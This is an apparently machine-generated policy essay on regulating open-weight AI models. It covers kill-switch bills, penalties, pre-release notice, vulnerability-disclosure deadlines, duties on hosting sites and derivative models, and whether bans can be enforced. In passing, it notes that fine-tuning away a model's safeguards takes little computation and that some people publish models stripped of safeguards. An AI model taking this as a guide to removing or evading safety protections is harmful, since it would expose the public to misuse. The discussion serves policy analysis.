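A power to switch models off would add little. Representative Ted Lieu's office has promoted a bill requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and Lieu has said that it would not affect open-weight models as written (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI Kill Switch Bill Needs to Be Passed This Year*). Yet the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) directs officials to consider how a developer makes its weights available when they decide whom to cover. They could use that clause to exempt open developers or to include them, but including them would achieve nothing once other people had copies of the weights.

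### Penalties

A penalty has to be large enough to matter to a company that has spent heavily on training. If each rented chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour, the example run would need about 83 million chip-hours and cost about $167 million. A $1 million fine for a missing report would be 0.6 per cent of that. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for failing to register would be smaller still, at $10,000 a day. Its penalties for defying an emergency order are much heavier, and wilful violations would be crimes, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

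The heaviest penalty should be for publishing without notice, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Late paperwork about a model that is still private does much less harm. Fines have little effect on a laboratory that has no assets or is in a country that will not collect the fines. The encryption rule rewarded people for sending the notice, and a modern law could do the same by giving developers who send one some protection from lawsuits. Developers would have a reason to comply even if they were unlikely to be caught, though victims would have fewer people to sue.

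### What notice after release can still do

Even a notice sent on day 240 has some value. Attackers need time to obtain hardware, retrain a model and choose targets, so a hospital that hears about a new hacking ability in the first week may still fix its systems before anyone attacks it.

Notices can also be used to build a register of models. Each entry could include a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file. Identical copies have the same fingerprint, so an investigator who finds a model on a criminal's server could tell whether it is the published version. But changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint, so it can't be used to identify altered copies.

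The register would need an entry for each new version, but European law does not clearly require one. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that later training by the original developer never creates a new model. On that reading, Kimi K3.1 Pro would apparently be the same model as K3, even though further training had made it much better at hacking. If the company in the example posted a similar upgrade on day 300, it would have to manage the new risks but not send a new two-week notice.

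The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially. Officials would have to review developers' reports but could ignore the public's. This is the wrong priority for open-weight models, because a victim or a security firm will usually know more about an attack than the developer does.

### Ninety days for the people who fix software

None of these rules requires a developer to warn the people who maintain vulnerable software, though such warnings are already customary in computer security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used programs, usually gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days so users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days.

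The company in the example could use its own model to search common software for flaws and report them privately. If it reported them on day 150, the software makers would have 90 days to finish their fixes before the release on day 240, but users would have no time to install the last of them. To give users the extra 30 days, the company would have to report the flaws by day 120, when training ends, or delay the release until day 270.

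The fixed deadline would help both sides. Software makers could not delay the release indefinitely by working slowly, and the company could not surprise them. The software makers would need to know only about the flaws in their own software, not about the model, which would reduce the risk of a leak.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. A researcher who reports a flaw has found one problem, whereas a published model can go on finding flaws that its developer missed. The number of reports could also overwhelm maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the draft released in June, had a section on support for maintainers of critical open-source software. The FRONTIER Act, which replaced part of that draft, has no such section. Biology also has no real equivalent of a software fix. DNA suppliers could tighten their screening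 within 90 days, but nobody could develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly.

### Duties on hosting sites

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* observes that open weights can divide control among the original developer, a hosting site, someone who fine-tunes the model and a company that builds a product with it. The notice rules so far deal almost entirely with the original developer.

A site such as Hugging Face could not reasonably judge how dangerous every upload is. Gorwa and Veale (2023) call such sites one of the trickiest problems in platform governance, because an AI model can both contain harmful content and be an open-ended tool. The site also cannot see how many training tokens a developer used, but it can count parameters. A 200-billion-parameter model is hard to overlook, because it takes up 400 gigabytes when stored at two bytes per parameter.

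Hosting sites could have a modest duty to ask anyone uploading a very large new model for the reference number of its notice, or a statement that none was required. The site could keep the file private until any standstill ended. This duty would affect few uploads and would catch honest mistakes. A developer determined to evade the rule could use BitTorrent or a foreign site, and small hosts would have to build a checking system that Hugging Face could afford more easily.

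Hosts could also pass on warnings and remove files when a court or agency orders it. Downloads of gpt-oss reached more than three million a month. At that rate, a site that took three days to act would allow about 300,000 downloads, although many of those would be automated or repeated. To warn people who had already downloaded a file, the site would have to know who they were, so people could no longer download those models anonymously.

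The FRONTIER Act might reach hosts indirectly. An emergency order would bind anyone who knew of it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. That could well include a site that kept hosting the developer's own page after receiving the order, but probably not someone who independently posted a copy.

### Notice from people who alter models

Under the European guidelines, a person who altered the example model would take on a developer's duties after using a third of the original computation, or 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Orrick notes that those duties would cover only the alteration. Fine-tuning away the safeguards would take only a tiny fraction of the computation needed to trigger them.

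A lower threshold, such as 1 per cent of the original computation, would cover serious projects. A modifier who reached it would spend about $1.7 million at the prices assumed above, close to the budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined when it retrained gpt-oss. But any compute threshold low enough to cover the removal of safeguards would also cover nearly every hobbyist.

When someone makes small alterations to a model, the duty to notify could depend on what they changed and whether they published the result. Uploaders could state on a form which model theirs builds on, whether it refuses fewer requests, and whether its training data included hacking or biological material. Hugging Face already lets uploaders name the base model. Filling in the form would take a minute, and people who kept their versions private would have no duty. Criminals would lie or avoid the site, but many people who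 publish models without safeguards advertise that they have removed them, so officials would still learn how quickly such versions appear and how popular they are.

The FRONTIER Act addresses derivative models only after an emergency. By default, an order would cover versions that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly working with them, so anyone else who made a derivative would be free to ignore the order even if it covered their model.

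### Could anyone enforce a ban on copies?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. The answers depend heavily on which copies the government wants to reach.

It could reach the best-known ones through hosting sites and cloud companies, as MacCarthy argues. He compares such a ban to the laws against copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images, which governments keep even though some people break them.

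Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* reports that American officials acknowledge they cannot realistically remove or block models that people have already downloaded and run themselves. Larger models, however, need more hardware to run privately. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the example model would take up 100 gigabytes and fit on two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the same compression, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would need 1,400 gigabytes and at least 18 such chips. A ban enforced through cloud companies would therefore inconvenience many users of K3 but relatively few determined users of the smaller model.

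MacCarthy's comparison also works better for some harms than for others. A ban that halves the number of people using a model for fraud will probably reduce fraud. A ban on a model that can help make a pathogen could remove 99 per cent of copies and still fail, because one group with one copy might be enough to cause the harm. For that kind of danger, almost all the benefit of enforcement comes before day 240.

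### Is notice without a power to delay only paperwork?

Critics may object that officials gain little from hearing about a release they can't stop, and for some of the rules in the table that is largely right. A report that arrives on day 240, when the weights are released, prevents nothing by itself. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, makes a related complaint under the heading "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events". It points out that three of the bill's four kinds of safety incident require no harm, so officials could receive many reports that did not justify an emergency order.

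The objection is weaker when the notice comes early and includes test results, because people other than the regulator can use the time. A power company that needed 60 days for repairs could finish a month before the release if someone warned it on day 150, and no official would have to delay the release.

Early notice can also change a developer's decision, as it did with OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6, at least when officials have some power over the developer, even if they don't use it. The British and American institutes had no such power over Moonshot, which posted Kimi K3's weights soon after the institutes published their findings.

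A notice without a standstill can therefore protect people who are able to prepare, but only if someone passes the warning on, the developer doesn't bring the release forward to day 160, and defenders can fix the danger in time.
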